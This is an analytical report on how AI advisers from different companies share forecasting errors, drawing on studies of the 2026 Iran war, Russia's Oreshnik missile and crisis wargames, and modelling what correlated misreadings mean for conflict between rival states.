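The overlap was larger between more accurate models. Kim and colleagues estimate that, on Helm, two models of average accuracy from the same company would match about 62% of the time, while two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would match about 74% of the time. Rival governments presumably want the most accurate advisers, so buying from different companies may add less variety than they expect. Part of this pattern may be harmless, though, because exam answer keys contain mistakes. When the key is wrong, all the models that pick the correct answer are counted as making the same error.

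Models from different companies can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A ministry could unknowingly buy a model closely related to its rival's, particularly if both suppliers started from the same open-weight model.

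Shared errors make it harder to use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a grader and marked other models' answers by comparing them with the grader's own. This method overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted shared mistakes as correct. A second model used to review an AI adviser's assessments could miss errors in the same way.

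The overlap persists in newer tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote was wrong even though some model had answered correctly.

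Models' answers can also scatter on questions they all get wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 exam questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models missed. Each question had ten options, so if the models had guessed at random among the wrong ones, about 23% of them would have chosen the most common wrong answer. The actual share varied fairly evenly across questions from 23% to 100%, which implies an average of about 61%.

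These questions were all about things people had written about, but *Shared Imagination*, a 2024 study, used questions about things that don't exist. One model made up a concept and wrote a multiple-choice question about it, and other models picked the "correct" answer far more often than they would by chance. Models may therefore give the same answer even when they have no information about the subject, although a question's wording can also give its answer away.

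The overlap in models' errors would matter little if people's errors overlapped as much. Kim and colleagues cite one comparison, by Wenger and Kenett (2025), in which models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. Forecasting questions are closer to crisis assessment than creative tasks are.

### A shared lean in forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes became known between 2019 and 2025. The correlation between each pair of models' signed errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Spiro cites an earlier study that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some noise.

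That comparison is probably unfair to the models. Two forecasters always face the same outcome, which pushes up the correlation between their signed errors on yes-or-no questions. Suppose that 40% of events happen, and that two forecasters pick their probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 20 points and no regard for each other or the events. The covariance of their errors is the variance of the outcomes, which is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The variance of each forecaster's errors is 0.24 + 0.2² = 0.28. The correlation between their errors is therefore:

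0.24 / 0.28 = 0.86

Two forecasters with nothing in common would have a higher error correlation than the 0.77 for Spiro's models. Real forecasters know something about the events, which changes the figure, but a correlation of 0.77 alone doesn't show that the models share a flaw. A fairer comparison would calculate the same correlation for individual people who answered the same 568 questions.

Spiro's evidence on the direction of the errors is better. All three models gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. Unexpected outcomes should roughly cancel out over this many questions, so the overestimates probably reflect a real bias.

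Whether this lean toward "yes" is hawkish or dovish depends on the question. An official who asks whether the rival will attack will get too high a probability of attack, and one who asks whether talks will succeed will get too high a probability of success. Two governments that ask the same question would share the error, but if one asks about attack and the other about peace, the lean would alarm the first and reassure the second.

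On geopolitical questions the models' average lean was about 7 points. Metaculus forecasters leaned the same way by almost the same amount on questions settled before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Spiro suggests that the models learned the bias from people. If so, officials in both capitals might share it without consulting any AI. (On the 19 geopolitical questions settled later, the human forecasts were about 7 points too low, but that is a small sample.)

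The models in this study are several generations old. Spiro gave them only each question's title and background, with no news, so they knew less than a real adviser would. The models may also have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right with more than 95% confidence, and leaving these out changed the average correlation only slightly, to 0.78.

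### Why old crises make poor tests

AI advisers are hard to test on past crises because their training data includes the outcomes. Telling a model that it is July 1914 and asking what will happen next doesn't remove what it learned about the First World War from its weights. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a study cited in Li, Li and Zhou's *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), found that telling models to pretend not to know an outcome doesn't reliably make them answer as if they didn't.

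Research on shared errors has a serious problem when models' training data include the outcomes they are asked to forecast. If two models were both trained on reports that a crisis led to war, both will give war a high probability, and the test will record two good forecasts, even though both models might have failed without those reports. If only one was trained on them, the models' errors will seem less correlated.

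Li and colleagues avoided most of this problem by testing models on a war that began after their cutoffs. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes on Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies in the Gulf, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

The researchers picked 11 moments from February 27 to March 6. For each one, they gave five models the same news articles, published up to then by 12 international outlets. Three of the models were American (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) and two were Chinese (Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B). The models gave probabilities on 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran would retaliate. At every moment, they also answered five broader questions, including how and when the conflict would end.

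This is the closest published test of how two rival advisers would use the same public news about events after both their knowledge cutoffs. But it mainly tests a recent event rather than an unfamiliar one, because the news articles described an earlier war between the same countries, in June 2025, although the killing of the supreme leader was much less familiar.

### When the war would end

The day before the strikes, the five models put the chance of a direct American attack at 75% to 90%. But they predicted that the confrontation would end fairly quickly and cleanly, because they interpreted the American buildup mainly as pressure for a deal. Once the fighting started, they predicted that further pressure would force Iran into talks. Li and colleagues read all the answers and summarized each model's main predictions, combining those of the two Chinese models.

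| Model | February 27–28 | March 1–3 | March 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | First de-escalation in 1–4 weeks, interim deal in 1–3 months | Informal pause in 1–3 weeks, fragile stability in 1–3 months | First real de-escalation in 2–4 weeks, then a frozen conflict |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Intense combat, then a ceasefire framework, in 2–8 weeks | Pause from exhaustion in 3–8 weeks, early talks in 3–6 months | Formal framework in 6–12 weeks |
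| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Decisive period of 2–4 weeks, transfer of power in 1–3 months | End of intense combat in 4–8 weeks | Intense pressure for 4–8 weeks, end of fighting in 3–6 months |
| Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 | De-escalation and political transition in 2–6 weeks | Pause and negotiated de-escalation in 4–8 weeks | De-escalation in 4–8 weeks, then a frozen conflict |

The United States and Iran agreed on a ceasefire on April 8, less than six weeks after the first strikes, and on June 17 their presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. The ceasefire collapsed on July 8. Al-Monitor's *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end* (2026) reported on November 2 that days of talks with Qatari mediators had brought no breakthrough. On December 5, PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile as leaders at Doha Forum* (2026) described the war as still showing no sign of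 ending.

The models predicted the first pause in the fighting reasonably well. The April ceasefire fell within the range Claude gave at the outbreak and the Chinese models' range for de-escalation, though it came later than GPT-5.4 had expected. Their shared mistake was about what would follow, since none of the summarized timelines includes a ceasefire that breaks down after three months or a war that continues into December. The closest prediction was a "frozen conflict", but the fighting had resumed.

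When the American and Chinese models' timelines were wrong about the war's length, they were too short. Because the timelines are forecasts of length, this is evidence that the models erred in the same direction. In the wargames, by contrast, models tended to escalate. The difference may come from the task, since the wargames had models play a leader trying to win, rather than predict events from the news.

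But the war's length is a single outcome, and people misjudged it too, including Donald Trump, who said on March 9 that the war was "very complete, pretty much." Li and colleagues didn't put their questions to human forecasters, so we can't tell from their study whether the models share a flaw or whether any sensible reader of the news would have been surprised. Judging the models by this war alone also risks the forecaster's dilemma, because the models might have been right about several shorter wars.

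### Counting joint failures

Li and colleagues didn't report how often the models failed together, but their appendix gives every model's score on every question. The score is 1 minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so a score below 0.5 means the model's forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. The counts below are a new tally of those scores.

All five models were on the right side on 27 of the 42 questions, and all five were on the wrong side on 2. They split on 11, with at least one model on each side. On the other 2, Kimi gave exactly 50% and the other four models were on the right side. Kimi was on the wrong side 4 times, Qwen and Gemini 7 times each, Claude 8 times and GPT-5.4 10 times. If the models had erred independently at these rates, all five would have been on the wrong side together on about one question in 8,000.

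Each pair of one American and one Chinese model also failed together more often than independent models would have.

| American model | Joint failures with Kimi K2.5 | Expected if independent | Joint failures with Qwen3.5 | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 1.0 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 0.7 | 4 | 1.2 |

These six pairs had 26 joint failures in total, about four times the expected number. The four pairs of models from the same country had 19, a little over three times the expected number. The American models were never all on one side of 50% with both Chinese models on the other. In this test, knowing which country a model came from would hardly have helped an official predict which mistakes it would make.

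A majority vote of the five models would have helped only a little, since it would have been on the wrong side on 6 questions, compared with about 7 for the average model. If the models had failed independently, the majority would have been wrong on only one or two.

The excess could come entirely from some questions being harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts. The identical news articles may have added to it. The exact ratios don't mean much because they come from 42 related questions about one week of one war.

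### The two questions that all five models missed

One question was whether Iran was likely to withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments after strikes damaged its Natanz nuclear site. The main one is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which Iran promised not to build nuclear weapons. The models' estimates of the chance of withdrawal ranged from 66% (Claude) to 95% (Gemini). Li and colleagues scored the answer as no.

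Iran apparently stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty long afterwards. In September, *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reported that lawmakers were trying to fast-track a bill to leave. In mid-November, *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (Press TV, 2026) reported that a senior member of parliament was still calling for withdrawal, which would make little sense if Iran had already left.

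The models were right that there was pressure to leave, but they expected it to succeed much sooner than it will, if it ever does. The wording of the question may also have contributed to the error. In its written answer, Claude called a formal withdrawal unlikely, so its 66% probably included lesser steps, such as refusing inspections.

The other joint failure was on whether the United States could deploy ground forces if the conflict escalated further. All five models' forecasts were fairly close to 50%, with scores from 0.30 to 0.45. The appendix doesn't list the outcome, but the models' reasoning was that air strikes alone were unlikely to achieve the American aims, so they probably gave a 55% to 70% chance to a deployment that didn't happen in time to count.

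Neither question had a deadline. Li and colleagues allowed at least a week for each event and scored it as no if it hadn't happened by the time they wrote, in mid-March. A forecast that the event would eventually happen would count as wrong under this rule, so part of the joint failure may come from the scoring. If the ground-forces outcome was indeed no, both errors also leaned toward "yes," the tendency Spiro found. In that case, the same models predicted both too short a war and too much escalation within it, so calling them simply optimistic or pessimistic would be misleading.

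### Where the models disagreed

The models' answers differed most clearly on the eve of the war. The news reported a huge American military buildup, but also that Omani mediators saw progress in talks in Geneva. Li and colleagues asked whether the United States could prioritize sanctions or diplomacy over military action. Gemini's estimate of the chance was 65%, GPT-5.4's and Qwen's were 60%, Kimi's was 41% and Claude's was 36%.

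A government that consulted GPT-5.4 might have kept its negotiators in Geneva, while one that consulted Claude might have started moving its aircraft. Claude and Kimi were on one side and GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen on the other, so again the split didn't follow the models' countries of origin.

Each model also gave high probabilities to both strikes and diplomacy. The two add up to 135% for GPT-5.4 and to between 126% and 140% for the other models. Both forecasts can be right, because a government can favor diplomacy one day and attack the next. But they suggest that an official who asked only about the talks would have come away with a calmer picture than one who asked the same model only about strikes.

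The models' average score was lowest, at 0.55, for a point on March 3 when nine countries were involved and Israel had sent ground troops into Lebanon. Scores also varied most at that point, from 0.35 for Claude to 0.78 for Kimi. This fits the view that errors scatter when a situation becomes confusing. But the result rests on only three questions, and much of the variation comes from one, about whether Iran would increase its support for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Kimi, Qwen and GPT-5.4 favored the correct answer, while Claude and Gemini strongly favored the wrong one.

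The questions about the damage to Natanz had the third-lowest average, 0.68, but one of the narrowest spreads, from 0.63 to 0.78. The treaty question lowered all five models' scores. The models therefore disagreed widely at one hard moment in this war and erred together at another.

Scores also varied by subject. The models averaged 0.79 on questions about energy and markets, such as whether gas prices would rise after Qatar halted production. They averaged 0.67 on questions about leaders' decisions, and the same on whether the war would spread. Two governments would probably get similar and fairly good advice about the price of gas, but worse advice about each other's leaders, where a mistake would be most dangerous.

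Some of the differences in score come from the scoring method, which rewards overconfidence. A model that estimates an event's probability at 80% has an expected score of 0.68 if it answers 80%, and 0.80 if it answers 100%. GPT-5.4's overall score of 0.63, the lowest of the five, may partly reflect its cautious forecasts, although they also favored the wrong outcome most often. Li and colleagues asked each question only once, so chance could also explain some disagreements.

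A small amount of later news also seems to have leaked into the early articles. Claude answered one question using news that was supposed to stop on February 28, but mentioned that Khamenei's son Mojtaba had become supreme leader, which the researchers' timeline dates to March 3. A news site may have updated an article after publishing it. Leaks like this would make the models' early forecasts look better than they were.

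### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

None of these studies tested an adviser that a government uses, working from that government's intelligence reports and instructions. The five models in the war study received the same news and no special instructions, which probably made their answers more alike than two governments' advisers would be. They were also not the strongest models available, and if Kim and colleagues' result on exams also holds for forecasts, stronger models might share more of their errors.

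None of the studies compared shared errors on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so they don't show that the overlap grows as a situation becomes more novel. A comparison of old and new crises would be hard to interpret, because the models' training data already includes how the old ones ended.

A workable test would use only questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet, some about routine events, such as scheduled elections, and others about events without precedent. Researchers would put all of them to the same models and to human forecasters. The models would probably fail together more often on the unprecedented events simply because those are harder to predict. To learn whether novelty also pushes the models toward the same mistake, researchers would need to ask for quantities, such as how many weeks a blockade will last, and check whether models that are badly wrong err in the same direction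 more often on unprecedented questions than on routine ones.

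## New weapons without a record

An accurate report on the first use of a secret weapon, unlike one on a coup, can still leave out nearly everything an official wants to know. Witnesses can describe the explosion, but not the weapon's maximum range, how often it failed in tests, how many more the enemy has or what would make the enemy use them.

An adviser can try to fill these gaps by calculating from physics, comparing the weapon with the nearest known one, or repeating what officials say about it. People tried all three on Russia's Oreshnik missile, and all three proved misleading. An AI adviser would have had the same limited evidence.

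### A missile that looked intercontinental

On November 21, 2024, Russia fired an unfamiliar type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Shalvey, Reevell and Martinez (2024) reported in *Kyiv says Russian ICBM strikes Ukraine, a claim denied by Western official* that Ukraine's military was "95% sure" it was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), while two American officials called it an intermediate-range one. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in a statement carried by the radio station WUTQ-FM that the missile's speed and altitude matched those of an ICBM.

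*The Oreshnik Ballistic Missile*, from the British think tank RUSI, explains that an ICBM is by convention a missile that can fly more than 5,500 km. The American think tank CSIS now classes the Oreshnik as intermediate-range, and its *Oreshnik* page gives American estimates of the missile's range as 3,500 to 5,470 km. The launch site was only about 800 km from Dnipro, and the reported flight time of 15 minutes suggests that the missile took an unusually steep path.

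A rough calculation shows why the altitude was misleading. It treats the missile like a thrown ball and ignores air resistance and the Earth's curve. To stay up for 900 seconds, the missile needs an upward speed of 9.8 × 900 / 2, or about 4,400 meters per second. To cover 800 km in that time, it needs a horizontal speed of about 890 meters per second. It climbs to nearly 1,000 km, about as high as an ICBM on a normal course. But if Russia had fired it at 45 degrees with the same total speed, it would have flown only about 2,100 km.

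That figure is only a minimum range, because nobody outside Russia knew how much weight the missile carried or whether it flew at full power. RUSI wasn't sure how many missiles had been fired, because videos showed several dozen objects falling. Ukrainian intelligence said there were six warheads, each releasing six smaller pieces.

The label may affect a language model's advice more than it affects the judgment of a soldier inspecting the wreckage. Much of the writing about ICBMs concerns nuclear war, so a model told that Russia had fired one might base its advice on that material.

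### The nearest known weapon

According to NSRI, a research institute at the University of Nebraska, the US Department of Defense linked the Oreshnik to the RS-26 Rubezh, and Ukrainian intelligence linked it to a project called Kedr. CSIS agrees that the missile is probably a modified Rubezh, an ICBM that Russia stopped developing in 2018.

So the comparison was probably sound, but some of what it suggested was wrong or unproven. Russia once planned to put the Avangard, a warhead that glides and maneuvers at very high speed, on the Rubezh, and some people speculated that the Oreshnik could carry it too. CSIS finds no evidence that it can. The independent Russian outlet Meduza (2024) gives the Rubezh four warheads, but the Oreshnik released six. Some Western analysts think Russia also removed one of the Rubezh's booster stages, which would explain the shorter range. An AI adviser with data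 only on the old missile can't determine which features the designers kept.

Language models may carry over too much from famous cases. In Napoleonic wargames run by League and Dawson, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. League and Dawson describe their testing as limited, but a model might also rely too heavily on a famous case when assessing a new missile.

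### What officials say about it

Reuters' *Putin says Russia's new 'Oreshnik' missile 'turns everything into dust'* (2024) quotes Vladimir Putin a week after the strike, describing dozens of homing warheads that hit at Mach 10, about three kilometers per second, and reach 4,000 degrees. Meduza reported that satellite images of the Dnipro factory didn't support his claim that it had turned to dust. Some warheads had punched holes in the roofs, and others had landed in a residential area.

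An adviser could have used Russia's own numbers to rule out its claim about the missile's destructive power, though physics couldn't settle the missile's range. Meduza cites a Russian government website that put the payload at 1.5 tons. At three kilometers per second, that mass has a kinetic energy of ½ × 1,500 × 3,000², or 6.75 billion joules, about as much as 1.6 tons of TNT. According to NSRI, Russia claimed destructive power close to that of very small nuclear weapons, but even the smallest American warheads of the Cold War had a yield of at least 10 tons.

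Debris later contradicted other claims. In Militarnyi's *Design of the Oreshnik Missile's Submunitions Revealed*, a Ukrainian defense ministry expert said that the falling pieces were 50 kg lumps of cast iron and that the warheads were unguided. The Kremlin says they are tungsten penetrators for destroying underground shelters, according to NV's *Experts question Moscow's claims about Oreshnik missile power* (2026). RBC-Ukraine reported that the supposedly brand-new missile fired in January 2026 dated from 2017. These findings come from Ukrainians, who have good reason to belittle the missile, though satellite images from Dnipro are consistent with modest damage. The same expert warned that a nuclear version could destroy a city the size of Kyiv, so an adviser would be badly wrong to conclude from the debris that the missile was harmless.

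The language of the question may affect how readily an adviser repeats such claims. League and Dawson cite a study in Nature by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that models gave more pro-government answers when questioned in the language of a country with tight press control. A ministry that asks about the Oreshnik in Russian might therefore get a more impressive description of the missile than one that asks in English, though the study wasn't about weapons.

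Repeated use of a new weapon only slowly makes its effects easier to predict. Russia had fired the Oreshnik at Ukraine three times by September 2026 (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*). In the second strike, near Lviv, the warheads opened at five or six kilometers and scattered their contents widely. In the third, at Bila Tserkva, they opened much lower, and all 36 pieces hit the same three garages. An adviser that had studied only the Lviv strike would have predicted a wide scatter at Bila Tserkva.

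The missile's purpose is also still unclear after three strikes. Russia described the first as a response to Ukrainian attacks with Western missiles, and the second as retaliation for a drone attack on one of Putin's residences, though American and European officials doubt that attack took place. Some analysts think the first strike was mainly a message to NATO. An adviser couldn't work out which of these explanations is right through calculation or by comparing the missile with the Rubezh.

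### The discombobulator

The Oreshnik at least left wreckage. The Washington Examiner's *What is this mysterious 'Discombobulator' that neutralized Venezuela's defenses?* recounts how President Trump hinted at a secret weapon over several appearances after the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. He first mentioned "weapons that nobody knows about," then said that the Venezuelans' equipment had been "discombobulated," and finally gave the weapon a name. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the Venezuelans had Russian and Chinese rockets but "pressed buttons and nothing worked." He said he wasn't allowed to talk about the device.

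Other explanations are more ordinary. The Standard's *Trump claims discombobulator used in Maduro capture* reports that a senior American official said Trump had probably conflated several capabilities, including cyber tools and acoustic devices. Particle.news' *Trump Names Secret 'Discombobulator' in Venezuela Raid, Leaving Key Questions Unanswered* summarizes New York Times reporting in which American officials blamed badly maintained or disconnected Venezuelan defenses, along with air strikes before the raid.

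All of these would explain why no rockets went up. Suppose an adviser gives a single secret device a 5% chance before learning that the launchers did not fire. If that outcome was equally likely under every explanation, the chance stays at 5%. Trump's account should raise it only a little, since he would gain from rivals believing in such a weapon whether or not it exists.

A later knowledge cutoff might make matters worse here. The training data of a model with a June 2026 cutoff probably includes hundreds of articles that mention the name, nearly all based on the same few remarks. If the model treats repetition as confirmation, it may tell Chinese officials that their air defenses are useless. A better adviser would tell them to find out whether the Venezuelan launchers were even connected.

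### What the builder knows

American officials can look up what their forces used in Caracas and give their AI adviser the answer, while Chinese officials have to guess. This is the strongest reason to expect rival advisers to disagree about a new weapon, even if both were trained on the same public record.

Suppose state B's new missile has worked in six of ten secret tests, and the nearest known missile works nine times in ten. B plans to fire 20. B's adviser, which has the test results, expects 12 to work, while A's adviser reasons from the older missile and expects 18. If B's adviser is about right, only A's makes a serious error. (Ten tests are not many. Six successes are compatible with a true reliability of anywhere from about 30% to 85%, so B's adviser shouldn't be very sure either.)

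The Oreshnik missile may be a real case. *Oreshnik Misses* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that a leaked letter from a Russian factory suggests a guidance fault that may make the missile miss by tens of kilometers. If that's right, Russian officials could have told their own AI adviser about the fault, while everyone else had only a row of ruined garages from which to infer whether Russia had meant to hit those garages.

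States other than the builder can also have private information about a new weapon. Before the Dnipro strike, the Pentagon had briefed Ukraine for days about a possible attack, and Russia notified the United States shortly before the launch, according to the defense publisher Janes. Ukrainian officials still misidentified the weapon.

Goldman and Grossman (2026) argue in *From Data to Victory* that militaries should compete to collect data and build models on it, instead of rushing to deploy AI. Governments that follow this advice should end up with advisers that have less in common, but only if the data reaches those advisers. Bresnick (2024) cites experts at a Chinese naval academy in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* who complain that some military data exists only on paper. Secrecy rules may also keep a weapon's test results away from a general-purpose adviser in any country.

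### Would better data change the advice?

An adviser may also receive a weapon's test results and give the same advice anyway. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran a wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. An American carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and each team advised the president on how to respond and when to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly told teams that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and its crew well or poorly trained. By the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the teams' advice, a misfire had caused Chinese casualties, and China either escalated or tried to keep the status quo.

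Three OpenAI models then played the same game, with one model acting out a whole team's discussion. Each model played 80 games.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts | Did the weapon's accuracy matter? | Did crew training matter? | Did China's behavior matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | No | No | Yes |
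| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | No | No | Yes |

The weapon's accuracy had no significant effect on the choices of the human teams or the models. With only 48 human teams, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the models played more games and also showed no significant effect. If this holds more widely, private test data would give two advisers different beliefs about a weapon without necessarily changing what they recommend.

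All three models also chose more often than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often let the new weapon pick targets automatically. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with each other, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

These models are long out of date, and newer tests cover more models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American graduate students in four simulated crises. The models picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Agreement was highest in a wildfire exercise that had only one round, which probably explains part of the drop. The models agreed with each other only moderately (0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

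*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

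Neither of these newer studies gave one adviser facts about a weapon and withheld them from another. A direct test would give one model a missile's test record and another only the press reports, then ask both how many of 20 missiles will get through.

### When neither side has seen it in battle

Test data shows how a weapon performs on a test range. If no one has used the weapon in war, its builder doesn't know how it will perform against an enemy who jams it, hides from it or shoots back. Both advisers have to answer those questions by reasoning from other weapons.

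Chinese military writers openly worry about this. Bresnick reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discuss obstacles to military AI. Several of the writers point out that China hasn't fought a war in over four decades, so it has no combat data for training intelligent weapons. Exercises are smaller and less intense than combat. Even battle data would be hard to use, because confusion and enemy deception make it impossible to label events reliably. Some writers doubt that data could ever give a machine combat experience. The articles predate most current language models, and many of the writers had no access to secret programs, but China still lacks combat data.

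Simulation is one remedy for the lack of a combat record. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, describes China's AI wargaming as a substitute for combat experience. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* says simulations are meant to train soldiers and supply data for a future "command brain". But somebody must decide how well a new weapon works in the simulation before it has been used in combat. If the programmers take that figure from an older weapon, the command brain will be trained on their guess as if it were an observed result.

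The writers Bresnick cites also suggest transfer learning, in which a model trained on one problem is adapted to a similar one with few examples. This also relies on analogy, and it fails in the same way if the two problems differ in important respects. China's military press seems aware of the general danger. Defense One (2025) reports that PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, warned commanders about depending on technology and amplifying biases in training data.

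American forces have much more recent combat experience than China's, but little of it is against an enemy as well equipped as China. Suppose both countries build large swarms of naval drones that neither has used in battle. The best public record of such weapons in combat is Ukraine's campaign against Russian ships in the Black Sea, and both countries' AI advisers will have learned from it. If Russia's ships were unusually badly defended, both advisers will expect too much of the drones. Each navy can test its swarm against its own ships but not the other's.

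## What a shared misreading does to a crisis between two states

Two navies that both overestimate their drones may be readier to fight than two that judge them accurately. But a shared mistake isn't always more dangerous than one that only one side makes.

Suppose several satellites belonging to rival states A and B stop working within an hour, and neither state caused the failure. Officials in both capitals ask their AI advisers what happened, and each adviser has a 60% chance of misreading the failure as an attack by the other state. If the errors are independent, both advisers misread it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. The last column of the table instead uses a correlation of 0.77, taken from Spiro's forecasting questions only for illustration.

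| Who misreads the failure as an attack | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Both advisers | 36% | 54% |
| Only one | 48% | 11% |
| Neither | 16% | 34% |

(The last column doesn't quite add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Each adviser is still wrong 60% of the time. The correlation raises the chance that both are wrong and the chance that both are right, and it lowers the chance that only one government gets a correct reading.

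### When the mixed case is safer

Let w₁ be the chance of war if only one side misreads the failure, and w₂ the chance if both do. Assume that no war follows if neither does. The correlation adds about 18 percentage points to the double misreading and takes about 37 from the mixed case, so the total risk of war changes by:

0.18 × (w₂ − 2w₁)

Shared errors therefore make war more likely only if a double misreading is more than twice as dangerous as a single one. If war follows 20% of double misreadings and 5% of single ones, the total risk is 9.6% with independent errors and 11.4% with correlated ones. If war instead follows 15% of single misreadings, the risk is 14.4% with independent errors and 12.6% with correlated ones. A different correlation or error rate would change these totals but not the threshold of two, as long as both advisers err equally often.

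Two alarmed governments are more than twice as dangerous as one only if each one's fear increases the other's, or if a calm government would have calmed an alarmed one. If each alarmed government decides independently and has a 10% chance of striking, the chance that at least one strikes is 19%, slightly less than double.

A calm government can reassure an alarmed rival by leaving its bombers where they are, sharing its data on the failed satellites or calling the rival's leaders. But reassurance takes time, and the calm government has to know that its rival is alarmed. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway, and Russian leaders briefly considered that it might be an American missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. Nobody in Norway knew about the misunderstanding, so nobody there could clear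 it up in those few minutes.

The mixed case, in which A is alarmed and B is calm, is worse if A thinks it has to strike first. B will have left its aircraft parked in rows, which makes a strike more tempting. If B were alarmed too, it would have dispersed them, and A would have less to gain. But two forces on high alert are more likely to have an accident.

### What the advisers get wrong

If each state's adviser concludes that the other state has attacked, each government's precautions can look like proof to the other. Suppose state A's adviser puts the chance that state B has attacked at 60%, and B then disperses its bombers. If the adviser assumes that an attacker is three times as likely to do this as an innocent state, the odds of an attack rise from 3 to 2 to 9 to 2, which is a probability of about 82%. But B may have dispersed its bombers because its own adviser told it that A had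 attacked.

Here a shared error could help officials who know about it. When the failure was an accident and A's adviser misread it, B's adviser did too 91% of the time with the correlation of 0.77, compared with 60% with independent errors. A's officials can therefore use their own adviser's answer as a rough guide to what B's adviser is telling its government. A frightened B would disperse its bombers whether or not it had attacked anyone, so A's estimate should stay close to 60% after the dispersal.

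If both advisers attribute the failure to a routine fault, they are right about this accident, but they would be wrong if a third country had sabotaged the satellites. In that case, neither government would protect its remaining satellites. The two governments would be in little immediate danger from each other, but that could change once they discovered the sabotage, because A might wonder why B had been so calm.

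Errors about a war's length or likely winner matter earlier, while the two governments are still bargaining. Political scientists often treat war as a destructive way to divide something that the two sides could have split by agreement. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100 points, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and a war would do 25 points of damage to each side. Fighting is worth 50 − 25 = 25 points to each, so both prefer any deal that gives each of them more than 25.

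| What the advisers tell their governments | Value of fighting to A | Value of fighting to B | A's share in deals that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 25 | 25 | 25 to 75 |
| The war will be short and cost each side only 5 | 45 | 45 | 45 to 55 |
| "You have a 70% chance of winning" | 45 | 45 | 45 to 55 |
| A short war, and a 70% chance of winning | 65 | 65 | None |

Either error alone leaves some room for a deal, but both together leave none, because the two governments would need at least 130 points in total and there are only 100 to divide. (All these numbers are invented.) Expecting a short war is the better documented error. When American and Chinese models misjudged how long the 2026 Middle East war would last, they predicted too short a war.

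A shared belief about who will win has the opposite effect. If both advisers tell their governments that A has a 70% chance, fighting is worth 45 points to A and 5 to B at the true cost of war, which leaves as much room for a deal as if both advisers had been right. B gets a worse deal than it should, but it has no new reason to fight. Peace can therefore be more likely when both advisers overrate the same side than when each overrates its own.

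### Noticing the danger from inside one government

A worried official might ask five models instead of one. Suppose attacks cause 10% of such satellite failures and accidents cause the rest, and that each model answers "accident" in 40% of accidents and 10% of attacks. If one model answers "accident", the chance of an attack falls from 10% to about 1 in 37. If five models give that answer and their errors are independent, it falls to about 1 in 9,200. But if the five models always give the same answer, the other four add no information and the chance is still about 1 in 37. An official who mistook those five answers for independent evidence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 250.

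Real models fall in between, and disagreement among them is still a useful warning. When all five agree, the official could check whether they relied on the same report and look for another kind of evidence, such as readings from the satellites themselves.

An adviser can also answer "I can't tell." With no evidence about the cause, that is the best answer to the satellite question, and officials go back to the engineers. But in a real attack, the same answer wastes time. Lai and Huang found a similar trade-off when they told models to check news reports.

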